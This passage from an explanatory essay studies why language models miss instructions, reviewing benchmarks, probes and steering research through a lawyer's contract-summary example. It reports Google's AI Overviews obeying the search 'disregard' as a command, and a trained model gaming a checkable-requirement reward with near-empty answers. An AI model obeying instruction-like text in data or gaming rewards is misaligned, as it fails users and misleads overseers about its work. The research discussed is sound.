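Bila and colleagues conclude that the models detect an unreliable speaker but don't act on what they detect. But the ratings and the questions came from separate conversations, so a model that asked badly may not have noticed the difference in that conversation. The averages imply that the experiment with questions had only four sessions per model, too few to conclude much from Claude's one extra question to Lisa. Bila and colleagues also left out Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1 because in a pilot they were fully confident whatever the instruction left out, so the three models tested were among the more sensitive available in late 2025.

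The human results come from a version of the task in which nobody answered questions. Even so, the half of participants who asked at least one question did so in response to 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. They weren't playing for the same points as the models, so this doesn't show that they would have scored better, but they did use the speaker's identity to decide when to ask.

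### A search for "disregard"

People who search for one word usually want its definition. In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results, failed to account for this context. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reported that a search for "disregard" produced the reply "Understood. Message disregarded," followed by a large blank space, with a dictionary entry further down.

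The same thing happened with "remember", "forget" and "finished", according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026), while most other words still produced definitions. Google acknowledged that AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and promised a fix. It told MacRumors that the fault was unrelated to the changes to Search it had announced that week, but none of the reports gives a confirmed cause.

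The reply would have made sense if someone had typed "disregard" to a chatbot. It fit the word's meaning, but the system treated the word as a command when the person wanted to know about the word itself. The relevant fact was that the person had typed it into a search box, and knowing more about what follows from "disregard" would not have prevented the mistake.

The model may never have received that fact. If the software around it passed on the bare word without marking it as a search, the model had little reason to treat it as one. Android Authority found that adding "definition" didn't seem to help, which suggests that the system also failed to use a clue in the query itself. The fault also affected searches that didn't resemble chatbot commands. When Futurism searched for "love me", the reply began "I love you!", as if the system took the search for a conversation.

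*Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that when Engadget's staff repeated a search in a private browsing window, Google showed the usual definition once and an AI Overview the next time. The correct result was the ordinary dictionary box, and the model may have played no part in it, so this doesn't mean that the model understood the search half the time.

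The lawyer's assistant could make the same mistake with the contract. If a clause reads "Disregard all earlier versions of this agreement", the assistant should treat it as one of the terms to summarise. If it took the clause as a command, it might ignore the earlier version the lawyer asked it to compare.

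## Telling missing knowledge from failed selection

Suppose the assistant was told to leave prices out of the summary, but the lawyer finds a sentence in it about "interest at 1.5% a month on overdue sums". If the assistant doesn't count interest on late payments as a price, it lacks knowledge, and an explanation should fix the problem in this contract and the next. If it does count the interest as a price and wrote the sentence anyway, selection failed, and an explanation would only repeat what it already knows.

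Six tests help to tell these cases apart. Each changes one thing and checks whether the mistake disappears.

1. **Ask directly.** Show the assistant several figures from the contract and ask which of them are prices.
2. **Give the requirement alone.** Ask it to rewrite the payment clause without prices, with no word limit, audience or condition.
3. **Reword it.** Replace "leave out the prices" with "don't mention any prices".
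4. **Move it.** Put the exclusion after the contract instead of before it.
5. **Remind the assistant.** Repeat "leave out the prices" just before it writes.
6. **Use a probe.** Look for the exclusion in the model's internal activity.

The lawyer should ask the direct question in a new conversation, because asking about prices reminds the assistant of them. The lawyer can run the first five tests on any assistant, but a probe requires access to the model's internals.

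| What happens to the interest charge | Likely diagnosis | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says it isn't a price and leaves it in every time | Missing knowledge | It reads "prices" more narrowly than the lawyer does, which the words allow |
| The assistant says it is a price but leaves it in even when the exclusion is the only requirement | It can state the rule but not apply it | It gave a memorised definition |
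| It removes the charge when the exclusion is the only requirement, but not in the full job | Failed selection | A longer text leaves more room for slips |
| It removes the charge under one wording and keeps it under another | It has the knowledge, but one wording fails to bring it to bear | The better wording gave more information |
| It removes the charge once the lawyer moves or repeats the exclusion | Failed selection | The repetition showed that the exclusion was important |
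| A probe finds the exclusion, but the charge stays in | The model registered the exclusion and didn't use it | The probe detected the topic of prices, not the ban |

A single run of each test proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the assistant removes the charge in 50% of runs without a reminder and 70% with one, the lawyer needs about 90 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

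### Asking the model directly

A wrong answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured what models know about many languages, using both the probabilities they assign to text and their answers to questions. In the languages with the most training data, the probabilities were more accurate than the answers by 47 percentage points for the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 and by 7 points for the largest. Some of this gap arose because these versions had not been trained to answer questions. But models with that training also had a gap, which shrank from about 23 points to 4 as model size increased. Direct questions are therefore a much better test of what a large model knows than of what a small one knows.

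Models can also apply a rule correctly but misstate it. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models learned a concept from examples, applied it to new cases and then stated it. The rules they stated contradicted 32% to 39% of their correct answers, mostly because they added conditions that the concept doesn't contain. Similarly, the lawyer's assistant might correctly remove the interest charge but then define a price as a fixed sum agreed in advance, which would exclude the interest charge.

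Asking the assistant to check its own draft reveals less than asking it about a list of figures. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models work out the laws of invented worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity. The models consistently missed many of their own errors when they reviewed their work. So if the assistant says that its summary contains no prices, the lawyer learns very little about what it counts as a price.

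### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A right answer can also mislead. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly looked real from the front.

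The main argument of Mancoridis and colleagues is that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. The researchers call a minimal set of such questions a keystone.

In their notation, an interpretation *f* labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. If a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on the keystone, it agrees everywhere. A language model might misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. Its *f* could then match *f*\* on the keystone but differ elsewhere, so passing the exam would not show that the model understands the concept.

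To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then set three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** deciding whether something is an example of the concept. The models got about 28% of these wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong.
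- **Generation:** producing an example that meets certain conditions. They failed 40% of the time, from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL.
- **Editing:** changing something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example. They failed 40% of the time here too.

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rate so that 1 would mean guessing, which gave the published figure of 0.55. A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look worse. The post also halves the rates for generation and editing, but those were not doubled, so its figure of 20% for each is too low.

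The post's stronger objections are about people. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition isn't a reliable keystone for humans either. The study also has no human baseline. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They also tested a stricter standard, in which a model passed the keystone only if it defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. Models that met this standard did only modestly better on new examples. They also list errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but such a list can't replace a human error rate. For the psychological biases, experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are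 overreacting. Some of the models' "errors" on these posts may be reasonable disagreements with the experts.

Another of their tests checks whether a model is consistent. The model produces an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then labels it as one or the other in a separate conversation. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, in under 2%. In a harder version, models wrote their own questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong in 33% of cases and GPT-4o's in 23%, possibly because o3-mini wrote harder questions.

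Some of these contradictions may be slips. In one example, Claude correctly answers that two people are third cousins if their great-grandfathers were brothers, then marks that answer wrong. It could have miscounted the generations without being confused about what a cousin is.

All the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) found a related gap, in which models could describe what a newly coined Chinese word meant but still fail to restore its source form. The paper notes that this task is rare in training data, so some of the failures may come from too little training on it.

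A lack of practice or skill could also explain the failed poem. GPT-4o could define the rhyme scheme and tell that its own words broke it, but it may have lacked the skill to end a line on a word it could rhyme two lines later. So when a model can define something but doesn't use it correctly, the cause isn't always a failure to select what it knew. If the lawyer's assistant can define a price and pick out the prices in a finished draft but still writes them, it would help to have it draft first and delete the prices afterwards.

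### Changing only the words

Giving a model one requirement by itself shows whether the model can meet it at all. Even frontier models fail some requirements that sound trivial. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, published in October 2026, Zhan, Hu and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with prompts that each contained a short question and a single requirement, such as a length of exactly eight words. The models met the requirement only half the time when it was worded plainly.

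They mainly wanted to find out how much the wording matters, so they wrote the same requirement in several ways and ran 100 questions three times with each wording. The table shows the eight-word target as an example, but they also tested targets of five, ten and twelve words.

| Wording | Answers of exactly the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly eight words" | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" | 50.1% |
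| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words" | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" | 28.9% |
| "Use no word count except eight" | 18.7% |

The last wording comes from a second round of tests. The plain wording scored 49.2% in that round, so the gap of about 30 points isn't due to a change in the baseline.

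The errors also got larger. With the plain wording, answers were off by 0.71 words on average. Half were exactly right, so the wrong ones missed by about 1.4 words, which looks like miscounting. With "avoid using any number of words other than eight", the wrong answers missed by about 4.2 words. A few very long answers could account for much of that average, but the larger misses suggest that some models were no longer aiming for eight words.

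Negative words can't be the whole explanation. "Do not fail to" did no harm, and some positive wordings did. In a separate comparison of nine models, the plain wording scored 54.9%. A longer positive sentence scored 48.2%, and one that put the number near the end scored 36.7%, almost as low as the worst "avoid" wording in that comparison.

Wording also mattered for other requirements, though not always in the same direction:

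- **Using a keyword exactly once.** Six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with a plain wording and 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. In a slightly larger group, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9%, as if some models had taken "avoid" to apply to the keyword itself.
- **Writing between 8 and 12 words.** The same six models succeeded 89.4% of the time with a plain wording and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording.
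- **Answering only in JSON, a strict data format.** Here "avoid" did best, with 20.6% against 13.1% for the plain wording.

All five annotators agreed that "your answer should have no length other than eight words" means the same as the plain wording and requires exactly eight words, yet models scored 12.2 points lower on the awkward version. The annotators interpreted the instructions but didn't write answers, so nobody knows whether people would also have made more mistakes with the awkward versions.

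A model that succeeds with one wording and fails with another evidently can do the task. It can also interpret "eight words" correctly, so explaining the concept would not help. The wordings differ in how reliably they get the model to apply the requirement, which is a failure of selection in a fairly narrow sense. With scores near 50%, however, a single success or failure could be luck.

The wording can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with the plain wording and fifth with "use no word count except eight", while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. A benchmark that words each requirement only one way therefore partly measures how well each model handles that wording. The differences might be smaller for models that reason before they answer, since Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off.

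The lawyer's limit of "under 200 words" is closer to the range of 8 to 12 than to an exact count, so its wording probably matters less. "Leave out the prices" is a greater concern because an exclusion has to name what it excludes. The lawyer could avoid the word "prices" by asking the assistant to "describe only the services and the dates", but that is a different instruction because it also drops the cancellation terms.

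### Moving a requirement and repeating it

In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, performance was 18 points lower when the number came late, but moving it also changed the rest of the sentence. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of position, and it doesn't test moving a requirement by several pages. Wang and colleagues moved a rule much further, but they did so by restating it beside the request, which may also have signalled that the rule mattered. To test position alone, the lawyer would have to cut "leave out the prices" from the start of the message and paste it after the contract.

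A reminder can reveal an ability that the model doesn't show unprompted. In the physics tests, a GPT model worked out the content of the invented laws but, with the original prompt, never organised them into basic principles and consequences. It could do so when the prompt asked for it. The paper concludes that a test without such a cue measures whether a model organises its rules "without being asked", not whether it can.

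However, that cue added information as well as emphasis, because it showed the model what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Many everyday reminders do the same. If the lawyer writes, "Remember to leave out the prices, including interest", and the assistant then removes the interest, it may have learned only at that moment that interest counts as a price. A fair test of selection repeats only the original words. Even this might work just by making the assistant more careful, which the lawyer can check by repeating the word limit instead. If the interest disappears then too, the assistant needed a general nudge rather than a reminder about prices.

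The opposite test supplies the information without the emphasis, for instance by adding a definition of "price" to the background documents. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tried this with terms that have special meanings in particular communities, such as Reddit forums and decentralised finance. Definitions repaired an average of 23% to 33% of the models' errors, depending on the group of terms.

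Definitions didn't consistently help more when a term's local meaning differed from its usual one. Among the Reddit terms, they fixed 29% of errors on words with a narrower or shifted meaning and 27% of errors on other words. Among the finance terms, the figures were 23% and 33%. A model labelled which words had such meanings, so the labels may be wrong. An error that remains after a definition is given could mean that the model being tested ignored the definition, couldn't apply it or needed some other fact. If defining "price" doesn't remove the interest, the lawyer can't conclude that the assistant already knew what a price was.

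### What a probe can show

One probe might check whether the model has registered the exclusion, and another might try to predict whether it will obey. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, training probes on the internal activity of small models from 2023 and 2024 to distinguish cases where a model would follow an instruction from cases where it wouldn't.

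The probes worked on tasks they hadn't seen in training but did little better than chance on new types of instruction. For example, a probe trained on keyword requirements might predict success with keywords in a new essay, but not success with a word limit. So Heo and colleagues didn't find a general signal that a model is about to comply. The signal they did find was related more to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. The wording tests by Zhan and colleagues show that phrasing still affects whether much newer models comply, but they don't show what happens inside them.

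A follow-up, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), compared ways of estimating whether a model has followed an instruction. Using the model's internal activity helped somewhat but wasn't good enough in complex cases, and existing methods did badly when the errors were subtle. An interest rate in one clause of an otherwise correct summary is a subtle error.

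A probe's high score also needs to be compared with the right baseline. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from 2024, to study which instruction it follows when two conflict. The best score was 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone gave about 0.80, so the probe added only about 0.17. The paper adds that a high score is to be expected, because something inside a model has to differ between the cases where it does one thing and the cases where it does the other. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which tries to predict success before a model writes anything, similarly includes a baseline that uses only the prompt's word count.

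None of these predictions shows that the model uses the information, which researchers have to test by changing it.

### Steering a model towards an instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, changed the internal activity of four small models to make them follow instructions. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, such as a request for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi with and without a demand for JSON. For each pair they recorded the list of numbers that represents the last token in a given layer, and then averaged the differences:

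v = average of (x₊ − x)

Here x₊ is the list with the instruction and x is the list without it. Facts about Messi affect both lists and largely cancel out, so v should represent mostly the JSON instruction. The researchers scale v to a suitable strength and add it to the model's activity while the model answers a new request.

When the prompt didn't include the format instruction, the models' output still met it about 10% of the time by accident, for example when it happened to contain no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included the instruction, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and steering clearly improved two of the four. Increasing the strength of a vector for brevity shortened one model's film plot from 324 words to 81 and then to 23.

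If steering makes a model obey an instruction it was ignoring, the model must have been able to obey, but it may not have registered the written instruction. The steering vector worked even when no instruction was given, so it carries information of its own, as a detailed reminder does. A better test of whether a model uses the written instruction is to remove the instruction's trace from the model's activity when it is obeying. If the model still obeys, it wasn't relying on that trace.

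Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from requests to keep a certain word out of the answer and found that these vectors made the word more likely to appear. They fixed this by subtracting a vector built from requests to include the word. One model told not to use the word "step" still wrote "by following these steps". With the subtraction, it wrote "by following this comprehensive guide".

This result also suggests caution in interpreting probes. A probe that finds "prices" in the model's internal activity might have detected the ban, or only that the model represents the topic of prices, which could make it more likely to mention them. To tell these apart, researchers would need to train the probe on prompts that all mention prices, with only some forbidding the model to include them.

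Steering can also damage the text. Stolfo and colleagues saw small drops in quality on most models, and in a few cases the output was repetitive or nonsensical. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes such problems partly to using a constant steering strength, and adjusts the strength as the model writes. *SAIF* (2025) steers with features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge and reports that the results sometimes follow only part of an instruction, especially on complex tasks. Steering strong enough to remove every price from the lawyer's summary might also remove the sentence telling the client there is a penalty for cancelling.

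## Keeping several requirements at once

The lawyer's assistant may be able to leave out prices, keep to a word limit and write for a lay reader when given each requirement separately, yet get one wrong whenever it has to do all three. Testing the requirements separately would not reveal this problem. The lawyer needs to know how often the assistant meets all the requirements at once, and the success rate on single requirements can be much higher than that.

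### Three scores for the same drafts

Researchers usually report two rates. The requirement-level pass rate is the share of individual requirements that a model meets. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks on which it meets all of them. Suppose the assistant writes two summaries for the lawyer, and the only fault is a price in the second. It has met nine of the ten stated requirements (90%) but completed only one of the two tasks (50%).

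A third score is the lowest grade an answer gets on any requirement. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grade each requirement from 0 to 1. They prefer the lowest grade to the average because an answer that completely breaks one requirement has failed, even if it meets the others. A summary that is perfect except for some legal jargon might get 0.7 for its audience, and so 0.7 overall. If its only flaw is one price, it gets 0, although its average grade is 0.8.

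If every requirement is either met or not met, the lowest grade is always 1 or 0, and its average over many tasks is the task-level pass rate. The third score therefore adds information only for requirements that a model can partly meet, such as suiting the client. It doesn't show whether a draft has one weak point or five.

### From 95% to 70%

Suppose an instruction has seven requirements, a model meets each of them 95% of the time, and missing one makes it no more or less likely to miss another. The chance that it meets all seven is

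0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

So three drafts in ten have at least one fault. To get the whole task right 95% of the time, the model would have to meet each requirement about 99.3% of the time.

The result changes if the failures are not independent. If each requirement is met in 95% of 40 drafts, it fails in two. If all seven requirements fail in the same two drafts, the other 38 meet every requirement and the task-level rate is 95%. If no two failures occur in the same draft, 14 drafts have a fault and the rate is 65%. Independence gives a result near the bottom of this range, so the lawyer would be better off if the failures occurred in the same drafts. Two drafts with seven faults each are also easier to spot than 14 drafts with one fault each.

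### Up to twelve requirements in one message

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measures how quickly performance falls as requirements are added. Vasileva gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve requirements, drawn from 36 types that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The table shows the curves she fitted to all the models' combined results.

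| Number of requirements | Requirement-level pass rate | Task-level pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% |
| 2 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% |
| 12 | 29% | 1% |

With one requirement, the two rates are the same by definition, and the measured value was 70.7%. One curve passes slightly above this value and the other slightly below it. With eight requirements, the measured rates were 40.7% and 5.7%.

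The task-level rate loses a little under a third of its remaining value with each added requirement, and its largest fall in percentage points comes between the first requirement and the second. Vasileva calls this drop a phase transition, a term from physics for abrupt changes such as water freezing, but her curves show no number of requirements at which performance suddenly collapses. She applies the term to the gap that opens between the two rates, which she attributes to multiplying many probabilities that are each below 1.

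She also reports the number of requirements at which each model first fails more than half of its tasks. It was seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude 4.7 Opus, and three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. These numbers are useful for comparing models, but they depend on the 50% cut-off. For a lawyer who could accept only one bad summary in ten, the limit would be much lower.

The lawyer's requirements are also easier than most of Vasileva's, which include spelling out a hidden message and writing a sentence that correctly reports its own word count. Some of the decline came from the test's limit on answer length, which includes any reasoning the model writes out. When she raised that limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens for Claude 4.7 Opus, the model rose from tenth place to second.

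Vasileva compared how often models met each requirement on its own and found that the average difficulty hardly varied with the length of the list, so harder requirements in the longer lists are unlikely to explain the result.

She then tried three remedies on three models each. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Having it check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts and counting the best, let it handle one or two more requirements. None of these remedies prevented the decline, so she concludes that the main way to improve is to make models more reliable at each single requirement.

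### Which requirements fail first

Models meet some requirements much less reliably than others. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* gave models up to 20 requirements at a time for texts such as marketing emails and internal memos. The success rate for avoiding a list of forbidden words ranged from 75% for Mixtral to more than 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Avoiding unsupported superlatives was harder for every model, with rates from 66% to 79%. Writing at a set readability level was harder for all except Mixtral, with rates from 42% to 81%.

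No model did well on every requirement. Gemini almost never used a forbidden word but formatted its text as dashed lists only 42% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was nearly perfect at the lists but used a forbidden word in about one case in five. The near-perfect scores for qualities such as a clear purpose are less impressive than they look, because another model graded these from 1 to 10 and half marks counted as a pass.

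A requirement that is easy by itself can also become hard when combined with others. In Vasileva's tests, models wrote the right number of sentences 100% of the time when that was the only requirement, but 54% of the time across all tasks. The rates for avoiding a single forbidden word were 98% and 90%. Relative to the original success rates, each added requirement reduced success about twice as much for requirements about a text's structure as for requirements about its words.

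The sentence counts are good evidence that these models had the knowledge they needed. A model that always writes five sentences when asked for nothing else can follow that instruction, but it can't reliably keep to the number while also choosing words, ordering sentences and avoiding letters. By the same reasoning, adding requirements probably threatens the lawyer's word limit more than it threatens a ban on one particular word. The risk to "Leave out the prices" is harder to judge, because that instruction covers many words and figures that the lawyer never listed.

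The order of the list may matter too, but the lawyer could not easily use this. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did better on requirements near the start, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models did better on those near the end. Vasileva shuffled her requirements and found almost no relation between position and success.

### Whether failures come together

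Vasileva concludes that a model's failures on different requirements are nearly independent. For 601 pairs of requirements, she calculated a correlation that is 0 if missing one doesn't change the chance of missing the other, and 1 if a model always misses both or neither. The average was 0.067. The few strong correlations had an obvious cause. For example, writing the wrong number of sentences and failing to make the first letters of the sentences spell a given word had a correlation of 0.50, because a text with the wrong number of sentences fails both requirements.

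But simple multiplication doesn't reproduce her results. In tasks with eight requirements, models met 40.7% of the requirements. Since 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1%, they should have completed almost none of those tasks, but they completed 5.7%. One reason is that the average mixes strong and weak models. Doing the calculation separately for each model and then averaging gives about 1.5%, which is still far too low.

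Much of the remaining difference probably arises because some tasks have easier requirements than others. A list of eight mostly easy requirements is far easier to complete than you would expect from the average. Vasileva's correlations don't capture this because each compares the same two requirements across tasks. Weak correlations can also add up across the 28 pairs that eight requirements form.

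A benchmark of conversations gives more direct evidence that some tasks are harder than others. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found that models completed 12.5% of tasks with three requirements, about six percentage points more than independent failures would predict, or roughly double the predicted rate. Of the tasks they analysed, 36% were completed by none of their 14 models and 4% by all 14. They conclude that some tasks make every requirement in them harder.

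Retries also suggest that failures are not just a matter of luck. In Vasileva's experiment, five attempts at the same task gave only about two-fifths of the improvement that independent attempts would have given. The five answers almost always had different wording, but the model tended to fail again on the same tasks.

So both descriptions can be right. Within a task, missing one requirement does little to predict which other one the model will miss, but failures are concentrated in hard tasks. If the assistant leaves a price in the summary of an unusually complicated contract, the lawyer should check the other requirements with extra care, and simply asking for a new draft probably won't help much.

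### Requirements elsewhere in the document

One proposed cause of these failures is that a model spreads its attention too thinly. Vasileva cites work by Lv and colleagues, who found that models attend to every sub-task in a prompt, including those that aren't relevant at the moment. Performance fell from 60% to 48% as the researchers added sub-tasks, and directing the model's attention to the relevant ones recovered 6 to 10 percentage points. The recovery is better evidence for this cause than the decline alone, because it came from changing the model's attention directly.

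If the main problem were that models spread their attention too thinly, adding requirements to one part of a document should make them do worse on another. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to write documents from an outline, with separate requirements for each section. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" three times, while the next had different rules. The test kept the number of requirements in one section fixed, added more to other sections, and measured how the first section's score changed.

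| Model | Average change in a section's score for each step up in requirements elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.5% |

The strongest models were barely affected, but GPT-5 nano, a small model, clearly was. Attention spread thin across the requirements is therefore a plausible explanation for small models but a weaker one for the best models, at least when each requirement has its own place in the text.

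The strongest models had more trouble when every requirement applied to the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 with an outline and 0.71 without one, although the tasks without an outline had far fewer requirements. Kimi K3 fell from 0.95 to 0.84. GPT-5 nano rose from 0.59 to 0.71, possibly because it gained more from the shorter list than it lost from having to apply every requirement to the whole document.

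The lawyer's instruction resembles the tasks that have no outline. The word limit, the exclusion and the choice of audience all apply to the same 200 words, so the assistant can't deal with them one section at a time.

Some of the lower scores may be due to flaws in the tasks. Goldstein and colleagues generated the requirements automatically and did not check the whole list for contradictions. Two rules that work well in separate sections can clash when both apply to the entire text. Another language model graded many of the requirements, and it agreed only moderately with human graders.

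Both pass rates can also be high when the model has hardly done the task. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a widely used set of exercises that rewards it for meeting checkable requirements. By step 180, its reward had reached the maximum, but its typical answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the typical answer was 18 words, and some answers consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated many times. They didn't see this collapse when they also rewarded the content the user had asked for.

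### Requirements added during a conversation

Users often add requirements as they go. The lawyer might ask for a summary, then a simpler version, and only then mention the prices. To test how models handle this, Xu and colleagues built conversations of four to ten user messages and spread one to three checkable requirements among them. They scored only the final reply, which had to meet every requirement stated so far. They kept a task only if a strong model had completed it within eight attempts.

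The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every requirement on 48.4% of these tasks, and the average over the 14 models was 25.1%. Many of the requirements, such as placing a keyword at an exact position, were hard even by themselves, and models met only 37.5% of all requirements. On average, models met every requirement on 33.4% of tasks with one requirement, 20.5% of tasks with two and 12.5% of tasks with three.

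The requirement-level rate stayed between 33% and 40% as the number of requirements grew, whereas in Vasileva's tests it fell steadily. She tested up to twelve requirements, so the ranges are too different for a close comparison. The way Xu and colleagues selected tasks may also have helped to hold their rate steady. They kept a combination of three requirements only if a model could meet all three at once, which would tend to remove the hardest combinations.

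The number of turns made no detectable difference. The share of models that completed a task rose by 0.53 percentage points per additional turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the true effect could easily be zero. How long ago the user had stated a requirement also made no difference. Models met requirements from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in meeting several requirements together, not in remembering them.

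That conclusion holds only for fairly short conversations. In another benchmark they cite, with 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell as the conversation grew, most of all when users kept adding requirements. In Wang and colleagues' long agent sessions, the model also followed a rule less reliably when the rule was far back than when it was right beside the request. The lawyer can probably rely on an assistant to keep following a rule for ten messages, but not for a whole week's work.

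When a user reveals an instruction piece by piece, the assistant may also guess what the user wants, write a complete draft, and then revise it too little as new details arrive. Suppose the lawyer first asks for a summary and the assistant assumes it is for another lawyer. When the lawyer says three messages later that it is for the client, the assistant might replace a few technical terms but keep a structure that only a lawyer could follow.

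The conversations in *COMPLEXIF* can't show how often this happens, because the tested models wrote only the final reply and never had to recover from their own bad guesses. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies. In the example Xu and colleagues print, those earlier replies also follow the rules. If this is common, they serve as reminders, and models could do worse in real conversations where the assistant has already broken a rule.

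Letting models reason before they answered helped considerably, raising the task-level rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. Vasileva found that planning made no difference, but her control had the same amount of space for its answer. Reasoning in the Qwen models increased the average output from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000, so the benefit may come from having room to try out and check an answer, not from writing a plan first. Senthil Kumar found the reverse for exact requirements in the earlier Qwen3 models, so the effect of reasoning depends on the model and the test.

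Models did much better on everyday requirements such as keeping a tone or staying within a topic, meeting 90.6% of them in a separate set of tasks. Each task had 6.8 requirements on average, so if failures were independent, models would meet every requirement in about 51% of tasks. The measured average was about 64%, which again suggests that failures cluster. These results are a better guide to the lawyer's request than those for exact word positions. However, changing the model that judged the answers moved a model's score by about 7 percentage points on average, although it hardly changed the ranking.

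### Requirements that get in each other's way

Requirements can also conflict with each other. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, most models did worse at writing at the required level of readability when they also had to use certain keywords, which were often long or technical. The correlation between the two requirements was −0.32 for Mixtral and −0.28 for Llama 3.3 70B. The lawyer's 200-word limit may similarly conflict with the goal of telling the client everything that matters.

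Vasileva found only one negative correlation among her pairs of requirements, and it was weak. However, she had removed combinations that her software recognised as contradictory. At twelve requirements, the software rejected about 98% of the lists it drew. Her result shows that compatible requirements seldom interfere with each other, but it provides little evidence of how often requirements conflict in lists that users write without checking.

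She also studied deliberate contradictions. Some tasks told the model to avoid the letter "e" but include the word "telephone". In this type of conflict, models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. In another type, which required numbers but banned digits, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement for numbers. So models are fairly consistent about which rule they give up in each type of conflict, and it isn't always the ban. If the lawyer's firm requires every summary to state the value of the contract, the model might well follow that requirement and ignore the lawyer's request to leave out the prices.

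Zhao and colleagues try to find conflicts before the model writes its answer. They split the instruction into requirements, have the model write eleven trial answers, and compare how well it meets requirement *j* in general with how well it does so when it also meets requirement *i*:

cost = (average grade for *j* − average grade for *j* when *i* is met) / average grade for *j*

Suppose the assistant's trial summaries get an average grade of 0.8 for explaining the client's duties, but those under 200 words get only 0.5. The relative drop is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.8, or about 0.38. Zhao and colleagues treat anything above 0.3 as a conflict. A drop near zero means the requirements are unrelated, which the researchers regard as a sign that the model may overlook one of them.

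The method then arranges the requirements in a tree, called a constraint graph, that keeps the total penalty as low as possible. If two linked requirements still conflict or are unrelated, a language model writes an extra instruction to connect them. For the lawyer, this might be "Give each duty one short sentence and leave out the background." The assistant receives the original instruction with these additions.

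With this method, GPT-4o's requirement-level rate rose from 78.9% to 88.7% on IFEval, an older benchmark of checkable requirements, and from 66.7% to 78.6% on a benchmark with more complex instructions. The method reached 84.5% and 73.2% without its extra instructions, which therefore account for a little under half of the gain. Zhao and colleagues also report that the method balanced 85% of conflicting requirements on IFEval, compared with 68% for a method that writes a draft first and then repairs it. They explain that revising a draft to meet one requirement often breaks the one it conflicts with.

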